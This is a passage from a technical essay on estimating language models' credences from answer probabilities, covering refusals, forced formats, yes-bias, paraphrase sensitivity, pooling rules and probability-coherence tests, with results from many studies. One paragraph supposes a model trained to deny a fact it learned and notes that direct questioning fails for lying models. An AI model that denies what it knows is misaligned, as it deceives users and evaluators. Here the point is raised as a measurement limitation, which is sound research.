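The first model's 0.60 is far less stable than the second's. If one percentage point of probability moves from yes to no, the first model's result falls to 0.40, while the second's falls only to 0.59. The first model's result is also harder to estimate without access to logprobs. An evaluator would get only about five usable replies from 100 attempts, and a share estimated from five replies has a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 96 usable replies, or more than 1,900 attempts.

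Even an exact ratio predicts the missing answers well only if the refusals would have split between yes and no in the same way as the answers. Developers train models to refuse particular kinds of statement, so this assumption can easily fail. For example, a model asked whether a named person committed a crime might say yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time if it never refused. If training makes it refuse in 90% of the cases where it would have said yes, since that would be an accusation, but in only half of the cases where it would have said no, it will say yes 6% of the time and no 20% of the time. The formula then gives 0.23 instead of 0.60.

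An evaluator can avoid this assumption by reporting a range. The lower end treats every uncounted reply as a hidden no, and the upper end treats every one as a hidden yes:

$$as(p) \;\le\; cr(p) \;\le\; 1 - ds(p)$$

The range is 0.60 to 0.80 for the Fincher question. For the model that refuses 95% of the time, it is 0.03 to 0.98, because that model's credence of 0.60 is based on only 5% of its responses. A simpler precaution is to report the expressed mass along with the credence. The Fincher result would then be 0.75 with an expressed mass of 0.80, and the other would be 0.60 with an expressed mass of 0.05.

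Refusals also need to be kept separate from admissions of ignorance, because a refusal such as "I can't discuss that" doesn't indicate what the model thinks about the claim. "I don't know" does indicate this, and by Keeling and Street's reasoning it belongs with the hedges.

### Forcing a yes or no

Many evaluators try to prevent hedges and refusals by allowing only two answers. Hofweber and colleagues mention doing this by adding the requirement to the prompt, or by restricting the model's output and rescaling the probabilities. They prefer neither, because each slightly changes the model or its input, and their method would then no longer apply to every model in its original form.

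If the software blocks every token except "Yes" and "No" and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the result is exactly the Yes-No approximation, which is 0.77 in the example. The model's underlying scores don't change, but after rescaling, a model that would almost always have refused looks as if it had answered. An evaluator who restricts the output should therefore record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before rescaling them.

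An instruction such as "Answer only yes or no" changes the input, and the model may redistribute its probability in any way. Suppose it now assigns 0.76 to affirmations, 0.22 to denials and 0.02 to everything else. The normalised result is 0.78, the same as when "Probably" counted as full assent. The hedges may have disappeared only because the model now outputs "Yes" where it would have output "Probably". In that case, we could not tell from an ideal answerer's "Yes" how sure it was.

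A high expressed mass also doesn't show that a forced answer reflects a view about the claim. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the answer options can raise expressed mass even without a question. A third option, such as "Unsure", at least gives the model a way to avoid choosing between the other two.

Hofweber and colleagues' wish for a method that applies to every model is a weak reason to reject forced formats. The bare question doesn't work equally well for every model either, since a base model may continue "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" with another question or the rest of an article. And the models they think may have beliefs, those trained to be truthful, can mostly follow an instruction to answer yes or no. A better reason for caution is that forced formats remove hedged answers.

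### A pull towards "yes"

A model may also tend to say yes whatever the question is. A single question can't reveal this, because the normalised formula makes the shares of assent and dissent add up to 1. The evaluator also needs to ask about the negation, for example "Is it false that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

Suppose that without bias the model would say "yes" to the original question three times as often as "no", which corresponds to a credence of 0.75. If a bias towards "yes" doubles these odds, they become 6 to 1, and the formula gives 0.86. For the negated question, the unbiased odds are 1 to 3. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, or 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.26.

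If the pull is equally strong for both questions, the evaluator can remove it. Let $o(p)$ and $o(\neg p)$ be the measured odds of yes against no for the claim and for its negation. The pull multiplies both by the same factor, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \sqrt{\frac{o(p)}{o(\neg p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{2/3}} = 3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to the original credence of 0.75. The method relies on the model understanding the negated question and on the pull being the same for both questions, so the evaluator should check whether a similar factor appears for other claims. The same calculation works for a pull towards "no", where the two credences add up to less than 1.

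A total above 1 can also come from contradictions in the training text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model trained on sufficiently contradictory text could give both a claim and its negation a credence above 0.5. A single pair of questions isn't enough to distinguish this from a general pull towards "yes", but the pull should appear across unrelated topics, whereas contradictions in the training text should affect some topics more than others.

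Hofweber and colleagues would count such a total against the model's rationality, not against their formula. They say a model can have credences even if its assent to not-*p* and its dissent from *p* differ in strength. This is reasonable, since people can also have incoherent credences. But an evaluator who finds a total of 1.26 can then blame either the model's beliefs or the method of measuring them, and can't use the formula to tell which is at fault.

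Coherence also doesn't require assent to not-*p* to be as probable as dissent from *p*. Suppose a model assents to *p* with probability 0.60 and dissents with 0.20, while for not-*p* it assents with 0.10, dissents with 0.30 and otherwise refuses. Assent to not-*p* is half as probable as dissent from *p*, but the credences are 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. This is because the extra refusals reduce assent and dissent by the same proportion, which doesn't affect the credence.

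### Where the two papers disagree

Keeling and Street also want a total of 1, but for the yes and no replies to a single question, where dividing by the total is enough. Hofweber and colleagues' remark is about two separate questions, so the papers don't conflict over whether credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. They also agree that counting only "Yes" is too narrow and that irrelevant replies distort the additive total.

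Keeling and Street disagree with Hofweber and colleagues about what the formula is for. Keeling and Street treat a credence as a real mental state and ask what a model's output probabilities reveal about it, so a bridge principle linking the two can be false even if it is convenient. Hofweber and colleagues propose defining a language model's credence in terms of those probabilities. If credence is defined as the balance of assent over dissent, leaving out hedges is part of the definition, and Keeling and Street's objection no longer shows that the formula measures credence wrongly.

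But a definition of credence still has to pick out something that works like strength of belief. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief is harder to give up in the face of new evidence or a conflict with other beliefs. An evaluator could test the ratio by finding some claims for which the formula gives 0.75 and others for which it gives 0.95, then showing the model similar evidence against each. If the ratio works like strength of belief, the model should give up the 0.75 claims more readily. If it didn't, calling the ratio a credence would be misleading, whatever the definition. Hofweber and colleagues' argument is philosophical and doesn't include such a test.

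The definition also covers only *revealed belief*, their term for the belief a model shows in its answers. They say that it won't work for a model that has learned to lie, and that it is unclear whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an essay on how to find out what models believe, warns that asking a model directly is not enough, because it may hallucinate or lie. Suppose a model has learned that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but further training has rewarded it for denying this. If it says no 99% of the time and yes 1% of the time when asked whether he did, the formula gives a credence of 0.01, the same as for a model that gives those answers because it learned the wrong director.

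## Rewording the question and combining the results

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the *Fight Club* question in three ways and calculates a credence from the yes and no replies each time. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" gives 0.90, "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" gives 0.70, and "Is Fincher the director of Fight Club?" gives 0.50. (These numbers are illustrative, as are any below that don't come from a named study.) All three questions concern the same proposition, so the evaluator hoped for *paraphrase invariance*, meaning the same number each time.

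Some differences between wordings disappear when the evaluator adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgement about a patient. The model assigns these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The most probable phrase changes, but the total is 0.60 both times. Similarly, "True" is a natural reply to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" but an odd one to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", so an evaluator who counted only "Yes" could mistake a change in phrasing for a drop in confidence. But the three credences above already include every way of saying yes, so their differences need another explanation.

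Low expressed mass can also exaggerate the effect of rewording. The same paper proves a limit on this. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model gives to any set of replies under the two wordings, and let *m* be the smaller of the two expressed masses. If the evaluator groups replies in the same way both times, the normalised credences differ by at most

$$\frac{2d}{m}$$

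With *d* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.80, the credences can differ by at most 0.05. With the same *d* but *m* = 0.05, as when a model refuses 95% of the time, the limit rises to 0.80.

### How much does rewording matter?

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns that express 38 kinds of fact. The language models of the time often filled the blank differently when only the pattern changed. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing, capital letters and separators, moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. According to a review in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), Cao and colleagues found that even strong models did much worse under their least favourable wording, and that this wording was often impossible to predict.

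Rewording seems to have less effect in more recent measurements, at least on average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) sorted models' replies to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into three classes and compared each class's share before and after paraphrasing. In 11 of 12 model settings, no share moved by more than 3.6 percentage points. In the other, which used the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, one share fell by 8.7 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models to choose, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 reworded questions, it found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the dog, or its equivalent, first.

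However, average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. If rewording changes ten answers in a hundred from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy is the same, but a fifth of the answers are different. *Same Question, Different Answers* therefore also reports a strict accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every paraphrase. Someone who wants a credence about *Fight Club* needs the answer to that one question to be stable, and an average over hundreds of others can't show that it is.

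A model's answer to an individual question sometimes changes when the question is reworded. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews tests in which models agreed or disagreed with political statements. Haller and colleagues found that some paraphrases reversed the answer. Other studies in the review found that larger models were generally steadier but still sensitive to paraphrasing and the order of the options. These tests could still miss changes that matter for credences if the evaluator records only which answer is more probable. A fall in that answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 would then count as no change.

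### Dixon's presentation experiment

Matthew Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* measured changes in the probabilities themselves. Each prompt defined three possible states and gave evidence about which one held. Dixon generated the evidence from fixed rules, so the correct probability of each state could be calculated exactly. Dixon also used a calibrated map, fitted on separate cases, to convert the model's probabilities into estimates of the correct ones.

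The experiment covered 24 scenarios, some with one clearly favoured state and others where the correct probabilities were more evenly spread. Dixon ran each twice on GPT-4.1-mini and on a model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. Before looking at the results, Dixon set a margin for how far the estimated probabilities could move and still count as equivalent. Dixon measured this movement with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

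| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini within margin | GPT-4.0-mini within margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence moved before the definitions | 70.8% | 81.3% |

With 48 measurements per model, paraphrasing pushed three estimates outside the margin for GPT-4.1-mini and none for GPT-4.0-mini. Moving the evidence pushed out 14 for GPT-4.1-mini and nine for GPT-4.0-mini. The reordered prompt contained the same information, so this is a failure of invariance. One possible cause is that such models process each token using only the text before it, so when the evidence comes first, they have to process it before reading what the states are.

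A model that always gave each state a probability of one third would pass both tests perfectly, so Dixon also checked that the estimates changed when they should. Removing the evidence made them much less accurate, increasing the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct probabilities by 0.173 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.200 for GPT-4.0-mini. Removing the starting probabilities or the detailed definitions had no clear average effect.

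In a smaller follow-up with 12 scenarios per model, Dixon added an irrelevant administrative sentence to some prompts and replaced a piece of evidence with contradictory evidence in others. The irrelevant sentence shifted 0.047 of the probability between replies for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.072 for GPT-4.0-mini. Contradictory evidence shifted 0.174 and 0.258, respectively, and the calibrated estimates moved in the correct direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs. Both models therefore responded more strongly to the evidence than to the irrelevant sentence. But the samples were small, and both were small OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The difference between the effects of paraphrasing and reordering is the more useful finding, because it suggests that testing only paraphrases will miss part of the problem.

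### Averaging over question forms

If a model's probability for an answer keeps changing with the wording of the question, an evaluator can try averaging it over several wordings. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this in a survey of 28 models. Each scenario described a situation and two possible actions. In one, a driver approaches a pedestrian crossing the street and can either slow down or accelerate and hit them. The survey had 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 without one, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother die.

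Their method adds up probabilities twice. For a given form of the question, it sums over all the replies *s* that choose action *a*. It then takes a weighted sum over the question forms *z*:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} w_z \sum_{s \in c(a)} P(s \mid z(x))$$

Here *x* is the scenario, *c*(*a*) is the meaning class of replies that choose *a*, and the weights $w_z$ add up to 1. The inner sum is over surface forms of the answer, and the outer sum is over surface forms of the question.

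Scherrer and colleagues used three templates. One asked for the letter A or B, another asked the model to repeat the action it preferred, and the third asked it to compare the two actions. They presented the actions in both orders for each template and gave the resulting six forms equal weight. They sampled five replies to each form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, then used a set of rules to match replies to actions, leaving out invalid replies. If a form produced no valid replies, they recorded 0.5 for it, the same score as if the model had chosen each action half the time.

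One model might average 0.5 by giving 0.5 under every question form, while another gives 1 under three forms and 0 under the other three. Scherrer and colleagues use two further measures to distinguish these cases. The first is the average entropy within a form, measured in bits, so an even split between two actions scores 1. It is 1 for the model that always gives 0.5 and 0 for the model that switches between 1 and 0. The second is *question-form consistency*, which is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's distribution from the overall average. It is also 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

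In the clear scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the better action, but six of the smallest were much less certain. The two measures showed different reasons for this uncertainty. Three of the six, from OpenAI, tended to be confident under each form of the question but gave conflicting answers across forms, partly because the order of the actions affected their answers. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were consistently unsure. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but some of the larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences, on average about as strong as an 80–20 split.

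High consistency doesn't guarantee a stable credence, though. For the Fincher question, the three wordings give probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. Their average, 0.70, has an entropy of 0.88 bits, while the average of their separate entropies is 0.78. The difference, 0.10, is the uncertainty due to disagreement between wordings, and subtracting it from 1 gives a consistency of 0.90. That is well above the 0.6 threshold Scherrer and colleagues set for calling a model consistent, even though the model looks confident under one wording and completely undecided under another.

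### Clarifying or rephrasing the question

Sometimes the answers disagree because the question has more than one meaning. "Who directed Carrie?" could refer to the 1976 film by Brian De Palma or the 2013 film by Kimberly Peirce. A model that has accurate information about both films might name each director half the time, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it lacks this information.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, propose a two-step method for such cases. A language model first writes several clarifications, such as "Carrie refers to the 1976 film". The evaluator then adds each clarification to the question, collects the answers and averages the resulting distributions. The entropy of that average splits into two parts:

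$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)}_{\text{uncertainty that remains}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of answers under clarification *i*, and $\bar p$ is the average of the *n* distributions. If the model answers "De Palma" with probability 1 after one clarification and "Peirce" with probability 1 after the other, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the two distributions. The average probability of "De Palma" is 0.5, but that isn't the model's credence in any claim about either film.

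On questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, the disagreement term identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. The method reached 0.898 with the dataset's own clarifications, so its main weakness is finding the ambiguity, which can be subtle.

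Hou and colleagues also used the method to detect wrong answers. They had a model rephrase the question instead of clarifying it, and used the total entropy as the score. On 200 search questions, the AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On 200 school mathematics problems, it was 0.897, compared with 0.882 for semantic entropy, a difference small enough to be chance. The results suggest that rewording a question can reveal errors that repeating it misses, at least for GPT-3.5, the model they tested.

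### Measuring how far the probabilities move

An evaluator can also treat a change in probabilities after rewording as a warning sign. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, assume that a good answer depends on a question's meaning, not its wording. A model that has learned the relevant connection should then give stable probabilities when the wording changes, while one that relies on superficial patterns should give different ones.

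Their method first has the model answer the original question, and records its token probabilities at each position in the answer. It then creates variants of the question. One version of the method uses five paraphrases written by a larger model. The other makes ten copies and deletes single letters from some of the longer words. The evaluator attaches the *original* answer to each variant and reads the token probabilities again, which takes one pass through the network because there is no new text to generate. Finally, the evaluator measures how far the distribution at each position has moved, using the Hellinger distance:

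$$D(p, q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The final score averages the distances over positions and variants and gives more weight to positions where the model was originally less certain.

If "Yes" and "No" are the only replies to the Fincher question, moving from 0.90 to 0.70 gives a distance of 0.18, and moving from 0.90 to 0.50 gives 0.32. The average of the two distances, before weighting, is 0.25.

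Li and colleagues tested how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, using four models and five sets of questions. The version with paraphrases beat the strongest earlier method by 1.4 to 3.7 AUROC points, depending on the question set. For Llama 3 70B on TruthfulQA, it scored 0.692, compared with 0.651 for the earlier method. Deleting letters worked slightly less well but still beat the earlier method on average, and it ran three to five times as fast as two methods based on sampling answers. When they replaced random words with antonyms, performance dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the method depends on preserving meaning and not merely on disturbing the text.

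Related methods change the input in other ways. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical justification for doing so. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* avoids sampling by calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's internal representation of meaning.

Like semantic entropy, these scores aren't credences. They don't show which answer the model favours, and they can't detect an error the model makes under every wording.

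### Pooling the three numbers

To get a single credence from 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, the evaluator has to pool them. The simplest rule is the plain average, 0.70. Another common rule averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds and taking a root:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The odds here are 9, 2.33 and 1. Their product is 21, and the cube root of 21 is 2.76, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

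| Wordings | Plain average | Log-odds average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50–0.90 |
| The same, plus a near-copy of the first at 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50–0.90 |
| The original three, plus a leading question at 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10–0.90 |

The plain average is the probability that the model will say yes to a wording picked at random from the list, assuming it says either yes or no. The log-odds average makes more sense if each wording multiplies the model's underlying odds by some factor and those factors cancel out. The correction for a pull towards "yes" relied on the same assumption when it combined the odds for a claim with the inverted odds for its negation.

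Log-odds averaging is very sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. If the first wording gave 0.999 instead of 0.90, the log-odds average would jump from 0.73 to 0.93, while the plain average would rise only to 0.73. Log-odds averaging also fails if a wording gives exactly 1, because the log-odds are then infinite. This can easily happen when the evaluator estimates each probability from ten replies.

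The evaluator must also decide whether to remove refusals before or after pooling. Suppose one wording gets 9% yes, 1% no and 90% refusals, and another gets 50% yes and 50% no. Removing refusals and normalising each wording first gives credences of 0.90 and 0.50, which average to 0.70. Pooling first gives totals of 0.59 for yes and 0.51 for no, which normalise to a credence of 0.54. Scherrer and colleagues normalise first, so a question form that a model nearly always refuses counts as much as one that it always answers.

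Choosing the weights is harder. Adding "Did David Fincher direct Fight Club?" to the list gives the evaluator almost no new information, but raises the plain average from 0.70 to 0.75. By adding enough near-copies of any one wording, an evaluator could move the average as close to that wording's number as they liked. Giving equal weight to every possible paraphrase wouldn't solve this, because there are infinitely many, and equal weights on an infinite list can't add up to 1.

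An analyst can also weight each wording by how often people use it. Scherrer and colleagues say that this would require a model of how a typical user asks questions. They leave the choice to the analyst and warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. Weighting by usage would suit a company that wants to know how often its users will get the answer "yes". It seems less useful for finding out what a model believes, because the result would change whenever people started phrasing the question differently.

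Grouping similar wordings before averaging would limit the influence of near-copies. If the two questions that start with "Did" form one group, the average returns to 0.70. But the evaluator could also group "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" with "Is Fincher the director of Fight Club?", because both start with "Is". That group averages 0.60 and the "Did" group averages 0.90, so the overall average becomes 0.75. No natural way to weight paraphrases is known, so any pooled number should be reported with the wordings and weights used to calculate it.

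### Reporting a range

The evaluator could avoid choosing weights by reporting that the credence lies between 0.50 and 0.90. Any weighted average of the three numbers falls in that range, and adding a near-copy of one of the wordings leaves the range unchanged.

Researchers who study *credal sets*, or sets of probability distributions, have developed rules for making decisions with such ranges. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* applies one of these rules to several versions of a single model, fine-tuned slightly differently on the same data. The lowest and highest probabilities that the versions give to an answer become that answer's lower and upper bounds. The system commits to an answer only if the answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain possible.

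The same rule works for different wordings. In the Fincher example, "yes" ranges from 0.50 to 0.90 and "no" from 0.10 to 0.50. The lower bound for "yes" isn't above the upper bound for "no", so the evaluator wouldn't commit to either. If the third wording had given 0.55 instead of 0.50, "yes" would range from 0.55 to 0.90 and "no" from 0.10 to 0.45, and the evaluator could conclude that the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" under every wording tested.

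The paper argues against averaging because it hides disagreement. Five versions of a model that each put most of their probability on a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability evenly over the five answers. Using the paper's rule, the system gave a single answer to 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model and test, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. These results come from differently trained versions of a model, so they don't show how well the rule would work for paraphrases.

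A range is also more sensitive than an average to a single badly written question, because it depends only on the lowest and highest numbers. Adding wordings can widen it but never narrow it. If the evaluator added "Surely nobody thinks Fincher directed Fight Club?" and got 0.10, the range would grow to 0.10–0.90, which is too wide to be useful. Ranges are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set of wordings, and the evaluator still has to decide which wordings to include.

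### Are paraphrases neutral?

That leading question doesn't belong, because it suggests an answer. But milder wordings may also suggest one. People often ask "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" when they have heard the claim and doubt it. Suppose that in ordinary text, questions starting with "Is it true that" get a yes 55% of the time, while plain questions get one 70% of the time. A perfect text predictor that had no information about the film should then give "yes" a lower probability after the first kind of question, because the wording is evidence about the likely answer.

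Paraphrases in published tests aren't always neutral either. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the originality of models' ideas for alien creatures, used five rewordings of its prompt. One of them adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which a writer could reasonably take as a constraint. Mistral Large 4, whose scores changed most, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.67 with the "evolved" version. But it averaged 7.97 with another rewording, so an added constraint can't fully explain the model's sensitivity.

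This objection weakens any argument that treats every change in probability as an error, and it casts doubt on Li and colleagues' assumption that the best possible model would be unaffected by paraphrasing. Invariance tests are still useful, but a good one has to separate harmless rewording from new information and check that the model's probabilities change only with new information. Dixon's experiment did this by pairing paraphrases with missing and contradictory evidence. The amount of text that changes doesn't reliably show which kind of change it is, since a long paraphrase can preserve the meaning while a single "not" can reverse it.

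Many studies use other models to check that a paraphrase is faithful. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* kept a reworded question only if two models independently approved it, and Li and colleagues report that two automatic judges each accepted over 90% of their altered questions. Such checks can catch a changed fact, but they could easily approve a paraphrase that uses "Is it true that", because the phrase changes what the question suggests without changing what it literally asks.

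An evaluator could test for the hint by trying the phrase on many unrelated claims. In the Fincher example, "Is it true that" cuts the odds of a yes from 9 to 2.33, a factor of about 3.9. If the odds fall by a similar factor for claims about chemistry and geography, the phrase itself is probably responsible. The evaluator could then repeat the test after telling the model that a computer program picked the wording at random. If the odds had fallen because the phrase signaled doubt, the drop should now disappear, so a drop that remained would look more like a bias.

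### Why should an average be a credence?

Even with neutral wordings and agreed weights, the evaluator would need a reason to think that the pooled number measures the model's degree of belief. Keeling and Street argue that any bridge principle based on a single prompt arbitrarily favours that prompt over others with the same meaning. They suggest that an evaluator might avoid this by collecting answers across many wordings, but add that this approach would need its own theoretical justification.

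One possible explanation treats each wording as a noisy measurement. People who measure a table several times average the results because they expect the errors to cancel out. For a model, this assumes that there is a single underlying credence and that wordings raise the number about as much as they lower it. A general tendency to say yes would violate the second assumption, because it would raise all three Fincher numbers and averaging would not remove the error.

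The first assumption may also be false. A model might have learned one association with "Did Fincher direct" and another with "the director of Fight Club", with nothing connecting them. Its average of 0.70 would then combine two separate associations and would not estimate a single belief. Scherrer and colleagues found it hard to interpret models that were confident under each question form but inconsistent across forms, because these models seemed to have definite beliefs that changed with the form of the question.

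The error-detection results are a good practical reason to ask a question in several ways, but they don't show that the pooled number is a credence, since a number can help predict mistakes without being one. To call it a credence, we would also need evidence that the model has a single attitude to the claim, however the question is worded.

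## Checking the numbers against the laws of probability

A single credence between 0 and 1 can't break the laws of probability, but a set of credences in related claims can. An evaluator can therefore ask a model about several related claims and check whether the numbers together obey those laws. The evaluator doesn't need to know which claims are true, so the check also works for forecasts about the future.

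### Four tests

The table lists four laws that credences should obey, each with an example that does. (These credences are illustrative, as are any below that don't come from a named study.)

| Law | Example |
|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | Fincher directed *Fight Club*, 0.80; he didn't, 0.20 |
| Exclusive answers that cover every possibility sum to 1 | Fincher 0.80; Tarantino 0.15; someone else 0.05 |
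| "A and B" gets the credence in A times the credence in B given A | Fincher directed it, 0.80; it came out in 1999 if he did, 0.90; both, 0.72 |
| A claim is never more probable than what it entails | Fincher directed it, 0.80; Fincher worked on it, 0.85 |

Some methods produce numbers that will pass a test whatever the model is like. For example, if an evaluator samples replies and reports the share of replies that gave each answer, the shares always add up to 1, so passing that test is no evidence about the model.

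In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure violations of different probability laws on one scale. They treat a model's stated probabilities as betting prices and calculate the largest profit a gambler could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a stock's next daily return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A gambler who bets a third of a dollar on each of the separate ranges, and a third against the combined range, makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

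Across 15 recent models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. These results came from asking each question in a separate conversation. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 related questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that credences from separate conversations often broke the laws of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. A model can adjust its answers to fit together when the questions share a prompt, so coherence there may show only that it can apply the laws to claims presented together.

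### Earlier results

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found incoherence in older models too. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about weather and political events, separately and in combination. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). The researchers checked the models' answers against eight such equations. The errors followed the same pattern as people's, and larger models made smaller errors.

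In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) wrote 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They paired each claim with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. GPT-4o's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 in 59% of cases. It gave the more specific version a lower probability than the original claim 66% of the time, and the more general version a higher one 74% of the time. The last two figures probably make GPT-4o look more incoherent than it is, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures, although the laws of probability allow them. Models that state round numbers will often give two claims the same probability.

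GPT-5 did much better on negation. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it which candidates would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1 almost perfectly. But it still sometimes rated "A and B" as more probable than one of its parts, so passing the negation test doesn't guarantee passing the others.

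### Three ways to measure confidence

Those studies relied mainly on stated probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) applied the tests to three measures of a model's confidence in an answer. The *stated* measure is the probability that the model writes after answering. The *true-or-false* measure is Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". *Grouped sampling*, which the paper calls SliCK, is the share of 16 replies that fall in the answer's group after a language model has sorted them by meaning.

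The main tests used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. To check whether its confidence in mutually exclusive answers summed to 1, the researchers used 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The same model grouped answers that meant the same thing, and the researchers averaged the confidence within each group and added up the averages. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for the true-or-false measure. The errors can be this large because a model can assign high confidence to each of several rival answers. If 16 attempts produce six different names and the model assigns 99% confidence to each, the total is 5.94.

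The stated numbers may be inconsistent because the model gave each one in a different conversation, after a different line of reasoning. A person might also be confident of one answer today and, after thinking about it differently, of another tomorrow. But this doesn't explain why the totals from the true-or-false prompt were almost as bad, since that prompt contained only the question and a proposed answer.

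Grouped sampling passes that test by construction, but did worse on others. Matta and colleagues tested entailment with MuSiQue, a set of questions that take more than one step to answer, in the style of "In which year was the director of Fight Club born?" Answering the second step alone, given the correct answer to the first, should be easier than answering the whole question, so they counted a violation whenever the model was more confident in its answer to the whole question. Grouped sampling produced violations on 31.0% of questions, compared with 4.9% for measures stuck near 1. When the researchers paraphrased questions from ParaRel, confidence changed by an average of 0.163 for grouped sampling and 0.025 for the measures stuck near 1.

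Matta and colleagues also tested nine other models on smaller samples. The five with entailment results had violation rates from 14% to 40%, but the standard errors imply that each rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions. The stated numbers also varied more across paraphrases than Qwen's did, by 0.12 to 0.64. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its average departure from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144, but barely changed its sensitivity to paraphrasing.

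### Passing without knowing anything

Most values from the stated and true-or-false measures were close to 1, so their low violation rates don't mean that they were more coherent. A model that gives 1 to every claim passes several tests automatically. The product rule holds because 1 × 1 = 1, no claim gets a higher number than one it entails, and paraphrasing a claim doesn't change its number. The model fails only tests that compare rival answers, or a claim with its negation.

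A coherence check can also miss probabilities that are too low. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked small models whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and separately whether its negation did. They counted a violation only if the two probabilities of "yes" added up to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of just 0.025, but it was decisive enough to count as committing to an answer on only 7.4% of the questions. "No" can be the right answer to both questions, because the premises may not establish either the conclusion or its negation. But a model that nearly always leaves the matter open will look coherent on this test whether or not it can reason.

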